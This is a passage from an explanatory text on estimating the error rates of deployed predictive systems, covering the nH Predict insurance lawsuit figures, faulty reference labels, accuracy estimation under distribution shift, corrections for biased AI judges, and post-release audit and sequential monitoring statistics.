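The 40 patients the alarm helped save are recorded as false alarms. If treatment had prevented all 80 cases, every alarm would be recorded as false, and every recorded case of sepsis would be one the system had missed. A hospital that judged the system by these records might switch it off, because each case it helped prevent would be counted as an error.

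Each patient has two possible outcomes, Y(0) if the staff do not act on the alarm and Y(1) if they do. Whether the alarm was right depends on Y(0), but if the staff act, they see only Y(1).

A decision can also make a system look better than it is. If a bank charges much higher interest to borrowers rated as risky, the extra cost may push some of them into default, which would appear to confirm the prediction.

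The simplest remedy is to run the system silently before anyone acts on its output, as the Boston researchers did when they tested Epic's new sepsis model without showing doctors the scores. Once a hospital relies on the alarm, it would have to hide some alerts at random to test it, and a hidden alert might have saved a patient.

### The "90% error rate" of nH Predict

One of the most widely repeated error rates for an AI system comes from a lawsuit over health insurance. In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth, a large provider of Medicare Advantage plans, over its use of a program called nH Predict. These plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. nH Predict compares a patient leaving hospital with a database of about six million others and estimates how much nursing or rehabilitation care the patient will need. The plaintiffs'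 *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used the program to override doctors and cut off care, knowing it had a "90% error rate".

The 90% figure is a reversal rate. The complaint alleges, "upon information and belief", that insurers or judges reversed over 90% of denials on appeal. It does not allege that anyone compared the program's predictions with what patients needed. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegation and suggests that the figure comes from data on the whole Medicare Advantage market. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports that the company has also said its medical directors make the decisions.

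The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but the study it cites covered a different market, the plans sold to individuals under the Affordable Care Act. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of denied requests across Medicare Advantage. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

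The closest official figures are in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). It examined requests to 19 insurers in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities. The insurers denied 12% of requests, patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. For denials by naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that developed nH Predict, the reversal rate was 97%. The report's summary does not mention nH Predict, and the figures cover requests to enter a facility, whereas much of the lawsuit is about cutting stays short.

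These reversal rates are very high, but they put almost no limit on how many of the other denials were wrong. The table applies each set of figures to 10,000 denials and counts a denial as wrong if the insurer or a judge reversed it.

| Source of the figures | Appealed | Reversed | Wrong denials, at least | Wrong denials, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First Amended Class Action Complaint* | 20 | 18 | 0.2% | 99.98% |
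| KFF, all Medicare Advantage requests | 1,150 | 928 | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| HHS OIG, nursing-facility admissions | 1,800 | 1,710 | 17.1% | 99.1% |

In the last row, 8,200 patients did not appeal, and the reversal rate would be the same however many of their denials were wrong. If they were too ill to appeal or did not know that they could, their denials may have been wrong as often as the appealed ones, and the overall error rate would be 95%. If people mostly appeal when they have a strong case, perhaps only 10% of the other denials were wrong, and the overall error rate would be about 25%.

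A reversal is also an imperfect sign that the denial was wrong. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked the necessary documents, and the insurers' trade group AHIP made a similar objection to the inspector general's findings, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* in Becker's. In such a case, the denial could be right given the file the insurer had but wrong about what the patient needed. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth pays the few claims that get near the end of the appeals process to stop them going further, and that it sends new denials to patients who win an appeal. If this is true, some reversals are tactical, and one patient can account for several.

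The American Hospital Association reports, however, that insurers reversed only 36% of denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, so a general habit of giving in does not fully explain the much higher rate for nursing facilities. That higher rate is good evidence that something was wrong with the first decisions there, but it is not an error rate for those decisions, and still less for the program. Even if every denial in the inspector general's data had been wrong, wrongful denials would have made up 12% of all decisions on requests. The error rate of nH Predict would depend on how many days of care it predicted and how many the patient needed.

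Comparing the program's predictions with actual stays might not reveal this. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth set targets to keep stays within 1% of the days the program projected. If staff met those targets, patients left at about the predicted time because the insurer stopped paying, and the program would appear almost perfectly accurate.

No court has ruled on the program's accuracy. In February 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* let two claims proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, and held that federal law barred the rest. At that stage, the judge had to treat the plaintiffs' allegations as true. In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents in six of seven disputed categories, at least in part, as Becker's reports in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in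 AI coverage denial case*. These documents include information about how the company built nH Predict, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

The court had not certified the case as a class action when UnitedHealth filed its answer in September 2026. The magistrate judge's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request certification and called for the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027. Those dates may slip, because the court's *Scheduling Order* of 1 September 2026 extended one deadline and asked the parties to propose changes to others.

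An insurer or regulator could measure the share of wrong denials by drawing 1,000 denials at random, appealed or not, and having independent doctors read the complete medical records. This would not require a trial or any random exceptions, but the result would depend on how reliable the doctors are.

### When the labels are wrong

A reference standard is whatever supplies the labels, such as a laboratory test or a panel of experts. If it is wrong on 10% of cases, a perfect system will appear to have an error rate of 10%. For yes-or-no decisions, if the system's true error rate is e, the reference standard's is r, and their errors are independent, the measured error rate is

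m = e(1 − r) + r(1 − e)

When r is 10%, a system that is wrong 2% of the time scores 11.6%, and one that is wrong 5% of the time scores 14%. The second system makes two and a half times as many mistakes, but their test scores are fairly similar.

Independence is often a bad assumption, because a model that learned from the experts' past decisions may have learned their mistakes as well. If it copied all of their mistakes and made no others, its measured error rate would be zero and its true error rate would be 10%. A faulty reference standard can therefore make a system look better or worse than it is.

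Disagreement among experts limits how low a measured error rate can go. Suppose two doctors give different answers on 18% of a set of yes-or-no cases. Any system must disagree with one of them on each of those cases, so its measured error rate, averaged over the two doctors, can't be below 9%, however good it is. One of the doctors must also be wrong each time they disagree, so their own error rates must average at least 9%. The 18% doesn't show how much higher that average is, because the doctors may also agree on wrong answers. A third doctor can settle the disagreements but usually won't see the cases where the first two made the same mistake.

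If the reference standard's own error rates are known, a tester can correct for them. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the usual formula in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Applied to the review of 1,000 insurance denials, q is the share that the doctors judge to be wrong and p is the share that really are. Se is the sensitivity, here the share of wrong denials that the doctors recognise. Sp is the specificity, the share of proper denials that they accept as proper. Suppose the doctors judge 30% of the denials to be wrong, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%. Then

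p = (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.75 = 20%

So 40% of the denials the doctors called wrong were proper. The correction also widens the margin of error from about ±2.8 percentage points to ±3.8, because it divides by 0.75.

That margin doesn't include uncertainty about the doctors' own error rates, which can matter much more. The same 30% would imply that 29% of the denials were wrong if the doctors' specificity were 95%, but only 8% if it were 75%. Finding out which is right would require testing the doctors on cases with known answers, and if such cases were easy to find, the review might not have needed the doctors' opinions. At a specificity of 65%, the formula gives a negative share of wrong denials, which shows that an input is wrong, but 8% and 29% both look plausible.

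## Estimating an error rate from unlabelled data

Once a system is in use, unlabelled cases accumulate, while labels arrive late, cost money or never come. An organisation would therefore like to estimate the error rate from the new unlabelled cases and the labelled cases of the original test. If both sets came from the same population, the old error rate would still apply. It may not apply if there is distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to test the system and those it handles in use.

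*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that nobody can estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled cases without an assumption about how the new data differ from the old. Even someone who knew everything about the old cases, their labels and the new inputs could not determine an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new cases. The assumptions must also determine how labels depend on inputs in the new data. Anyone who knew that could write down the best possible model for the new data, so estimating a model's accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best model.

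### One set of data, two error rates

Suppose a model diagnoses an infection from a single feature x, which is 1 if the patient has a fever and 0 otherwise. Half the patients in the test were infected, and 90% of the infected patients and 30% of the others had a fever. The model calls everyone with a fever infected, so it misdiagnosed 20% of the patients.

In use, only 36% of patients have a fever, compared with 60% in the test. There are at least two possible reasons. One is covariate shift, where a different mix of patients may now come to the clinic, but a patient with a fever is as likely to be infected as before. Another is label shift, where the epidemic may have receded so that only 10% of patients are infected, but the infection causes fever as often as before.

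| | In the test | In use, covariate shift | In use, label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, infected | 45% | 27% | 9% |
| Fever, not infected (wrong) | 15% | 9% | 27% |
| No fever, infected (wrong) | 5% | 8% | 1% |
| No fever, not infected | 35% | 56% | 63% |
| **Error rate** | **20%** | **17%** | **28%** |

In both of the last two columns, 36% of patients have a fever and 64% do not, so more unlabelled data would not show which case applies. The model has become slightly better in one case and much worse in the other, so a clinic that guessed wrong about the cause could keep a model it ought to withdraw. If the clinic makes no assumptions, the error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, since perhaps everyone with a fever is now infected and nobody else is, or the reverse.

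If the clinic knows which kind of shift has occurred, it can estimate the error rate correctly by reweighting its labelled test cases. Garg and colleagues' result means that no single method can be right in both situations.

### Relying on the model's confidence

Most classifiers assign a probability to each possible answer, and the probability of the answer they choose is their confidence. A model is calibrated if it is right on 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level. The simplest way to estimate accuracy without labels is to average the model's confidence over the new cases.

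In the fever example, a model calibrated on the test would have a confidence of 75% for patients with a fever and 87.5% for the rest. Its average confidence in use would be 83%, which implies an error rate of 17%. That estimate is correct under covariate shift but 11 percentage points too low under label shift. The method implicitly assumes that predictions made with a given confidence are correct as often in the new data as in the old.

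Garg and colleagues proposed a variant, average thresholded confidence, which doesn't need the model's confidence figures to be accurate. Suppose a model got 100 of 1,000 labelled cases wrong. The tester finds the confidence level that exactly 100 of the 1,000 cases fall below, say 70%. If 180 of 1,000 new cases fall below 70%, the estimated error rate is 18%. The estimate holds as long as the number of cases below the threshold still matches the number of errors after the shift, even if the cases below it aren't the ones the model got wrong.

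This worked much better on standard image collections. For ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, Garg and colleagues used new photographs that differed from the old ones because of how they were collected. Average confidence missed the true accuracy by an average of 6.0 percentage points, even after recalibration on the old data, while the thresholded version missed by 0.8. Both did far worse when the new pictures showed kinds of animal or object that were absent from training. On four such datasets, average confidence missed by an average of 22 to 30 points, and the thresholded version by 7 to 18.

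Error rates estimated from average confidence tend to be too low, which is the dangerous direction. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Average confidence in effect measures how far the model's probabilities are from its own answers, and no other set of labels could be closer to those probabilities. Suppose that half the radar echoes in the training data came from targets and half from waves. In rough seas, the detector reports a target in 90% of echoes, and its confidence is 95% every time. Average confidence gives an error rate of 5%. But if half the echoes still come from targets, at least 40% of the detector's answers must be wrong.

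This doesn't prove that average confidence always understates the error rate, since a model can also be too cautious. In the radar tests, though, it usually did so when the true error rate was high. Zang and colleagues trained eight detectors, each on one recording of about a minute from the sea off Yantai in China, and tried each of them on 70 other recordings made over three days in varying conditions. When the detectors only had to tell targets from waves, average confidence missed the true error rate by 32 points and thresholded confidence by 27. (These averages give each band of true error rates equal weight, so the recordings on which a detector failed badly count for a lot.)

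The paper's own method compares the detector's outputs with the proportions of targets and waves in the training data, instead of with the detector's own answers. In the invented example, it would estimate an error rate of 41%. In the radar tests, its estimates were off by 3.8 points, and those of a refined version by 2.2. With five classes, the estimates were off by 9.5 and 6.2 points.

The improvement is large, but it depends on the proportions staying the same. That is plausible for one stretch of sea over three days. If 90% of the echoes had come from targets, however, the detector could have been right 95% of the time and the method would have estimated an error rate of 41%. A hospital that used the method during an epidemic might mistake a real rise in infections for a failing model.

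### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to train the same kind of model twice from different random starting points and count how often the two copies disagree on new cases. For yes-or-no decisions, if each copy is wrong in a share e of cases and both are wrong in a share c, they disagree in

2(e − c)

of cases. This equals the error rate e only if the copies share exactly half of their errors. If each is wrong 20% of the time and nine-tenths of those errors are shared, they disagree on only 4% of cases. Shared errors are likely, as Zang and colleagues point out, because the copies have the same design and learned from the same data. In Garg and colleagues' tests, this method missed by 6 points on the re-collected ImageNet photographs and by 24 on handwritten digits and photographed house numbers from new sources.

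Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, look for the most damaging disagreement they can find, and use it to calculate an upper limit on the error rate. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with the first on the old cases and to disagree with it as much as possible on the new ones. Then

error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + (disagreement on new cases − disagreement on old cases)

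plus a margin for sampling, which is about 3.4 percentage points with 10,000 cases of each kind at 99% confidence. The idea is that the critic stands in for the truth. If even a critic built to contradict the model can't find a simple rule that fits the old data and makes the model look bad on the new data, the true rule probably doesn't make it look bad either.

In the fever example the critic can use only x, and the worst case is a critic that classifies every patient as infected. It disagrees with the model about patients without a fever, who were 40% of the test and are 64% of patients now. Before the sampling margin, the limit is 20% + (64% − 40%) = 44%. This is above both 17% and 28%, but it is too loose to help the clinic choose between them.

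The assumption is that the true labels differ from the model's predictions no more than the critic's do. Rosenfeld and Garg checked this assumption on 11 image collections, including satellite pictures and tissue slides, and compared their limit with the earlier estimates.

| Method | Average miss | Shifts where the true error rate was no higher than predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% |
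| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Rosenfeld and Garg's limit | 15.0 points | 99% |

An estimate that was too high as often as too low would score about 50% in the last column, so the two confidence methods clearly tended to underestimate the error rate. Rosenfeld and Garg also found that this bias grew as the true error rate rose. Rosenfeld and Garg's own limit gives up some accuracy to avoid this, which is a good tradeoff for someone deciding whether a system is safe to use.

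The limit held in only 75% of cases when developers had used domain-adversarial training. This training makes old and new data look alike inside the model, so the critic has few differences to use. Rosenfeld and Garg could predict this weakness from the assumption.

### Alarms without labels

It might be easier to detect that a model has got worse than to estimate how bad it is. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) built an alarm to detect this. They train a model whose last layer has a range of plausible settings, then draw from that range to produce many slightly different versions of the model. On batches of old cases, they record how strongly the main model disagrees with the version that differs from it most. The alarm goes off if the disagreement on a new batch is higher than on 90% of the old ones, so about one batch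 in ten should cause a false alarm when nothing has changed.

They tried the alarm on three shifts known to harm accuracy. With batches of 50 cases, it detected the shift 99% of the time for lymph-node slides from new hospitals, 74% for re-collected photographs, and 69% for heart-disease patients at different hospitals. With batches of 10, the rates were 89%, 40% and 38%. The heart-disease results varied greatly from one training run to the next. On hospital records, where the task was to predict death within 14 days, the alarm mostly stayed silent through several years in which accuracy barely changed. It went off when a model trained on adults aged 18 to 52 was given the records of enough older patients.

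The mathematical guarantees assume that the correct answer for a given input has not changed. If a new strain of the infection stopped causing fever in some patients and a harmless virus began causing it in others, the number of feverish patients might stay the same, and no alarm that uses only inputs could detect the change. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of their alarm can fail even when the assumption holds. If the alternative versions already disagree with the main model as much on old cases as they ever do on new ones, the alarm detects real deterioration hardly more often than it goes off by mistake, however many cases arrive. This failure is less likely when the main model is more accurate.

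Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict where the first will make large errors, and watch whether the share of new cases it flags rises. The second model only has to rank cases roughly, which is easier than predicting the size of each error. The method also assumes that the share of cases the second model wrongly flags doesn't rise above its level in the old data. Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't always hold exactly, but they found only small violations.

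The alarm was tested on American census data. A model learned to predict whether people in one state earned more than $50,000 in 2014, and was then applied to people from the other states over five years. About 2% of the alarms were false, but the method caught only 48% of the harmful shifts. An alarm is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, but silence is much weaker evidence that nothing is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has got worse, and that the alarm catches 48% of such cases and never goes off falsely. If the alarm stays silent, there is still a 34% chance that the model has got worse.

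### Whether past shifts are evidence about the next

People trust these methods mainly because they worked on earlier distribution shifts. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that relying on this record assumes that whatever made a method work before will hold next time. They connect this assumption to David Hume's question of what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past, but they don't pursue the philosophy.

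Treating each shift as one case gives a partial answer to the statistical version of the question. If a method had worked on 100 shifts drawn at random from those that organisations face, the zero-failure bound would put its failure rate on such shifts below about 3%. But researchers chose the shifts in these tests largely because labelled data existed, and many come from the same few collections. If a method's successes on 11 collections amount to only 11 independent cases, the bound is 24%, and even that assumes the next shift is of the same general kind.

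There is some direct evidence on how well a method's record carries over to new data. Rosenfeld and Garg left out one image collection, adjusted the older methods until they were cautious enough on the rest, and then tested them on the one left out. The methods came fairly close to the intended level of caution but fell short. Thresholded confidence did much worse when it was moved from photographs to radar, although the results were averaged differently, which exaggerates the contrast.

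A method's past success is weak evidence when nobody knows why it succeeded. It is stronger evidence when the method's assumption is explicit and people can check it in the new setting. For example, a hospital may be able to use laboratory counts to check whether an infection has become more common, and therefore whether a method that assumes constant proportions is safe to use. The assumption behind average confidence, that the model is still calibrated, is harder to check because doing so requires labels.

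### Correcting many cheap labels with a few good ones

A modest number of labels can replace these assumptions. In the fever example, properly testing 200 randomly chosen patients would distinguish an error rate of 17% from one of 28% about 97% of the time. Expert labels are expensive, but machines can now produce rough labels in huge numbers. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a method of the same name, developed from older survey-sampling techniques, that combines the two kinds of label.

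Suppose that a machine judge looks at N decisions and that f is its verdict on each, 1 for wrong and 0 for right. Experts label a further n decisions, and Y is their verdict. The judge also marks those n decisions. The estimate of the error rate is

R = (average of f over the N decisions) − (average of f − Y over the n decisions)

The first term is the judge's estimate of the error rate. The second is the amount by which the judge overstates that rate, measured where the experts' answers are available. If the judge's estimate is too high by b on average, the second term is also b on average, so subtracting it gives an unbiased result even when the judge is badly biased.

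Say the judge marks 100,000 decisions and calls 6% of them wrong. Experts label 500 others and find 50 errors. The judge calls 30 of those 500 wrong, and 25 of its 30 verdicts are correct. It has understated the error rate by 4 points, so the estimate is 6% + 4% = 10%. The 95% margin is

±1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y)/n + variance of f/N)

or about ±2.1 points. The 500 expert labels alone would have given the same 10% with a margin of ±2.6. The judge's 100,000 verdicts have been worth about 270 extra expert labels, which is useful but much less than the size of the machine-labelled set might suggest. What matters is how often the judge and the experts disagree. If they disagreed on only 1% of decisions, the margin would be about ±0.9.

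A bad judge can make the estimate less precise. One that marked 40% of decisions as wrong at random would widen the margin to ±5 points. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the judge's verdicts by a weight λ, which it chooses from the data. At λ = 0, the method uses only the expert labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight, and that with a suitable weight its variance is no greater than with the expert labels alone.

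The method requires the experts' cases to come from the same population as the rest. If they label last year's decisions, or only those that customers complained about, the correction may be wrong for the other 100,000. The judge must also not have been trained on the cases the experts label. The simple formula for the margin fails when errors are very rare. If the judge and experts agreed on all 500 decisions, the formula would give a margin close to zero, but by the zero-failure bound they could still disagree on up to 0.6% of decisions.

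### AI judges

Developers of language models now often use another language model to judge answers, because people can't read millions of them. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), such judges make systematic errors that depend on the wording of their instructions, the order of the answers and the judge's background knowledge. Most evaluations nevertheless treat their verdicts as true or apply only rough corrections.

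*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. A model that is right 90% of the time would score 84%, and one that is right half the time would score 60%. The judge understates the better model's accuracy and overstates the other's, which shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 24. Evaluators can correct the scores with the Rogan–Gladen formula from the last section if they know the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which they can estimate by having people label some of the same answers.

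The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, called Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J for two judges marking two small models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many academic subjects.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
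|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, Mistral Large was barely better than chance at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but considerably better with Qwen's. Stronger judges may do better. Still, a judge may not mark every model equally well, so it would be unwise to measure its reliability on one model and reuse the figures for others, though evaluators who want to save on labels are tempted to do so.

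Correcting both models' scores with figures from only one of them can be worse than not correcting at all. Suppose a judge is right about 75% of model B's answers, whether they are good or bad, but only 60% of model A's. A is 80% accurate and B is 70% accurate. The judge passes 56% of A's answers and 60% of B's. If evaluators correct both scores with the figures for B, they get 70% for B, which is right, but 62% for A, and would conclude that the better model was eight points worse. Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in the biology data, with a confidence interval that clearly supported the wrong ranking.

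In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ was steadier because it uses human labels for the model under test. Each new model therefore needs fresh labels, which removes much of the saving in labelling work. Even the Rogan–Gladen correction needs some labels for every model until evaluators have established that the judge's error rates are the same across models.

The human labels have errors too. In the earlier example, 10% is the share of decisions that the experts would call wrong if they reviewed them all. If they miss one wrong decision in five and never mark a correct one as wrong, the true rate is 12.5%, and adding more machine verdicts would not reveal the difference. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct a judge's measured reliability for mistakes in the human labels. The correction requires known human error rates and assumes that, for a given correct answer,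 the judge's mistakes are independent of the human labellers' mistakes. This assumption is doubtful when a wrong answer is fluent, because it is likely to persuade both the judge and the labellers.

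## Monitoring after release

Before release, testers can only approximate the cases a system will handle. Once it is in use, the organisation running it can sample the real ones. The term "monitoring" covers at least four activities, but only auditing a random labelled sample estimates an error rate.

Suppose an insurer's program decides 10,000 claims a week and gets 1% of them wrong, until an update raises the error rate to 2%. The insurer might be watching the inputs for drift, by comparing this week's claims with last year's. This needs no labels and would reveal an influx of unfamiliar claims. It would miss the rise in errors, because the update changed the program and left the claims as they were. (The label-free alarms in the last section are elaborate versions of this idea.)

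The insurer might also count complaints and incidents. If 5% of people with wrongly decided claims complain, a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% will raise complaints from five a week to ten. But complaints would also double if the error rate stayed at 1% and a newspaper story made people twice as likely to complain.

A third option is to compare outcomes with those of cases handled another way, for example by sending some randomly chosen claims to human staff. This estimates the difference between the two methods, which is sometimes enough. Suppose a hospital randomly assigns patients to two groups, and 4% die when doctors see an alarm's alerts while 5% die when the hospital hides them. The alarm appears to save one patient in 100, even though nobody has counted the false alerts. Detecting a difference of that size reliably takes about 6,700 patients in each group. Without random assignment,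 the death rates may differ for other reasons.

Finally, the insurer can draw an audit sample by picking decisions at random from live use and having experts establish the right answer for each one. The share of decisions the experts find wrong is an estimate of the error rate.

### Drawing an audit sample

The sample has to include decisions that nobody complained about, and the staff whose work is under review should not influence which decisions are selected. It is also safer if reviewers judge each case before they see the system's answer, since they may otherwise defer to it.

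An audit does not have to reverse any decisions, so it is much easier to justify than making random exceptions, such as lending to people the model refused. But an audit can't replace those exceptions where the label depends on what would have happened if the decision had been different.

Reviewers also need an agreed standard. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the program's false positive rates. Using the same data, the developer replied that the program met a different definition of fairness, under which a given score should correspond to the same risk of reoffending in every group. The paper proposes that auditors first state a limit the system must respect, then estimate the risk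 that the system is breaking it, along with the uncertainty in that estimate.

### How long a rise goes unnoticed

The insurer wants to notice if its error rate goes from p₀ = 1% to p₁ = 2%. It will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real rise. The number of labelled cases it needs is roughly

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

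where 1.645 comes from the 5% and 0.842 from the 80%. This gives about 800. The insurer would expect eight errors in 800 cases at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at 13. If it audits 50 claims a week, it needs 16 weeks to collect the sample. Over that time the program makes about 1,600 more errors than it would have made at the old rate.

| Audits a week | Weeks to reach 800 | Extra errors by then | Audits a year |
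|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | 1,600 | 2,600 |
| 200 | 4 | 400 | 10,400 |
| 800 | 1 | 100 | 41,600 |

The insurer has to pay for the audits every week, even when nothing has changed, because it doesn't know when the rise will come.

The alarm depends on about eight extra errors turning up in the sample. Because the sample contains one decision in 200, the program has made about 8 × 200, or 1,600, extra errors by then. To notice a rise from one error in 10,000 to two, the insurer would need about 80,000 labelled cases, which would take 31 years to collect at 50 a week. In that time the program would again have made about 1,600 extra errors, which may be tolerable if each is a late payment but not if each is a death.

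These figures are optimistic. They assume that the error rate rises just as a new batch of audits begins, and that the insurer already knows the old rate. Even under these assumptions, the audits have a one-in-five chance of missing the rise. If the insurer has to estimate the old rate from an audit sample too, it needs about 1,800 cases from before the change and 1,800 from after. If each label takes three months to arrive, as it may when the right answer depends on how a patient fares, the insurer makes another 1,300 extra errors while it waits.

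### Looking every week

The calculation above assumes that the auditor tests the results only once, but an auditor who gets new results every week will want to check them every week. An auditor who ran a separate test at the 5% level on each month's new cases would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the system never changed. Repeatedly testing the running total also raises the chance of a false alarm, but by less.

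The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a solution, the sequential test, in the 1940s. To apply it, the insurer's auditor starts with a score of 1. Each wrong decision doubles the score, because errors are twice as common at a 2% error rate as at a 1% rate. Each correct decision multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, which lowers it by about 1%. The auditor raises the alarm if the score ever reaches 20.

If the error rate is still 1%, the score has no tendency to grow, because the average multiplier is

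0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1

The score is like the money of a gambler who starts with £1, plays only fair games and cannot go into debt. Such a gambler has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever holding £20. So the auditor can check the score after every case, for as long as the system runs, and the total chance of a false alarm is still at most 5%.

If the error rate is 2% from the start, the alarm comes after a little over 800 cases on average, so the test detects a rise of that size no sooner than a 16-week batch would. At an error rate of 5%, the alarm comes after about 130 cases, or less than three weeks.

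This version of the test reacts slowly after a long good record. After two years at 1%, the score will typically have fallen to about one ten-millionth, and if the rate then doubled, the score would take roughly two more years to climb to 20. Engineers avoid this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it drops below 1, a method called a CUSUM chart. The insurer would then notice the doubling after about 600 cases on average, or 12 weeks. But it would lose the lifetime guarantee and should expect a false alarm about once every three years. I don't think that is a serious drawback for most organisations, but somebody has to be willing to investigate each alarm.

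### Reports without a denominator

Incident reports cost far less than audits, and organisations often have nothing else. The number of reports is a product of three things:

reports = decisions × error rate × share of errors that people report

A hundred error reports from a million decisions would mean an error rate of 0.1% if people report one error in ten, and 2% if they report one in 200. Often nobody outside the company knows the number of decisions either.

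*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much incident reports reveal by comparing them with better data on autonomous cars. The AI Incident Database collects incidents mostly from the news. California requires companies that test autonomous cars on its roads to report every collision within ten days, along with the miles they drive. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded at most four incidents a month involving autonomous vehicles, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, which rose to at most 0.20 after allowing for late reporting.

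The researchers also used each source separately to sort each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". The sources agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the database also seems to include crashes outside California and crashes of supervised Teslas, and counts this small are noisy. Still, anyone relying on the news reports would have learned almost nothing about how collisions varied from month to month.

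Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed flat, but the number per million miles declined gradually. Abraham and colleagues attribute the incidents to growth in driving rather than growing danger. Chance could easily have produced a decline of that size (p = 0.27), so the safer conclusion is that the data show no sign of a rising rate.

They propose adopting a practice used in epidemics, in which experts declare what phase an outbreak has reached without waiting for exact numbers. In their own trial, they read the incident reports and picked out the dates when companies began or stopped driving in California. They acknowledge that this identifies changes in the amount of driving, not in the risk per mile. They had already analysed the state's records, so the trial is weak evidence that a panel of experts could manage without those records.

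Incident reports are better than audits at revealing kinds of error that nobody had thought of. An audit that samples one decision in 200 will probably miss a strange failure that happens once, but the person it happens to may well report it. An audit can then establish how common that kind of error is.

### When operating logs can support a claim

Companies also keep logs, some for their own use and some because regulators demand them. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, ask when such records can show how well a system performs. Their main example is California's disengagement reports, which count how often a test car's automated driving gives way to a human. Journalists and investors might be tempted to rank companies by these counts, but a company can have few disengagements because it drives on easy roads. The state itself says that the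 reports are not meant for comparing companies. (Federal crash reports have similar limits, which the section on what "better on average" means takes up.)

Lin and colleagues describe five ways a log can fail to match a claim. These mismatches are easiest to see in a hospital that wants to use its log of dismissed alerts to show that a sepsis alarm is accurate.

| Mismatch | What could go wrong in the hospital |
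|---|---|
| Construct | Doctors dismiss some correct alerts, so a dismissal is not the same as a false alarm |
| Exposure | The log counts dismissals but not the patients or alerts they came from |
| Domain | The figures come from intensive care, but the claim covers every ward |
| Capture | The log omits alerts that doctors ignored without pressing a button |
| Governance | The supplier chose the definitions and nobody else can see the data |

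One proposal, called an evaluation contract, is for evaluators to start with the claim and write down, for each of these points, what the data must contain to support it. Nobody has tried this yet, but the IELTS marking records met most of the conditions, which is why the exam body could count its errors.

The governance problem is the hardest to solve, because the company that runs a system usually has the best data about it and the strongest interest in a good result. If evaluators shut the company out, they would not have the mileage or the number of decisions. Lin and colleagues suggest outside audits, published methods and controlled access to the data. They also say organisations must plan for this before release, since nobody can later recover information that the system did not record. The missing time stamps on the English-test recordings are an example.

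### What practitioners find difficult

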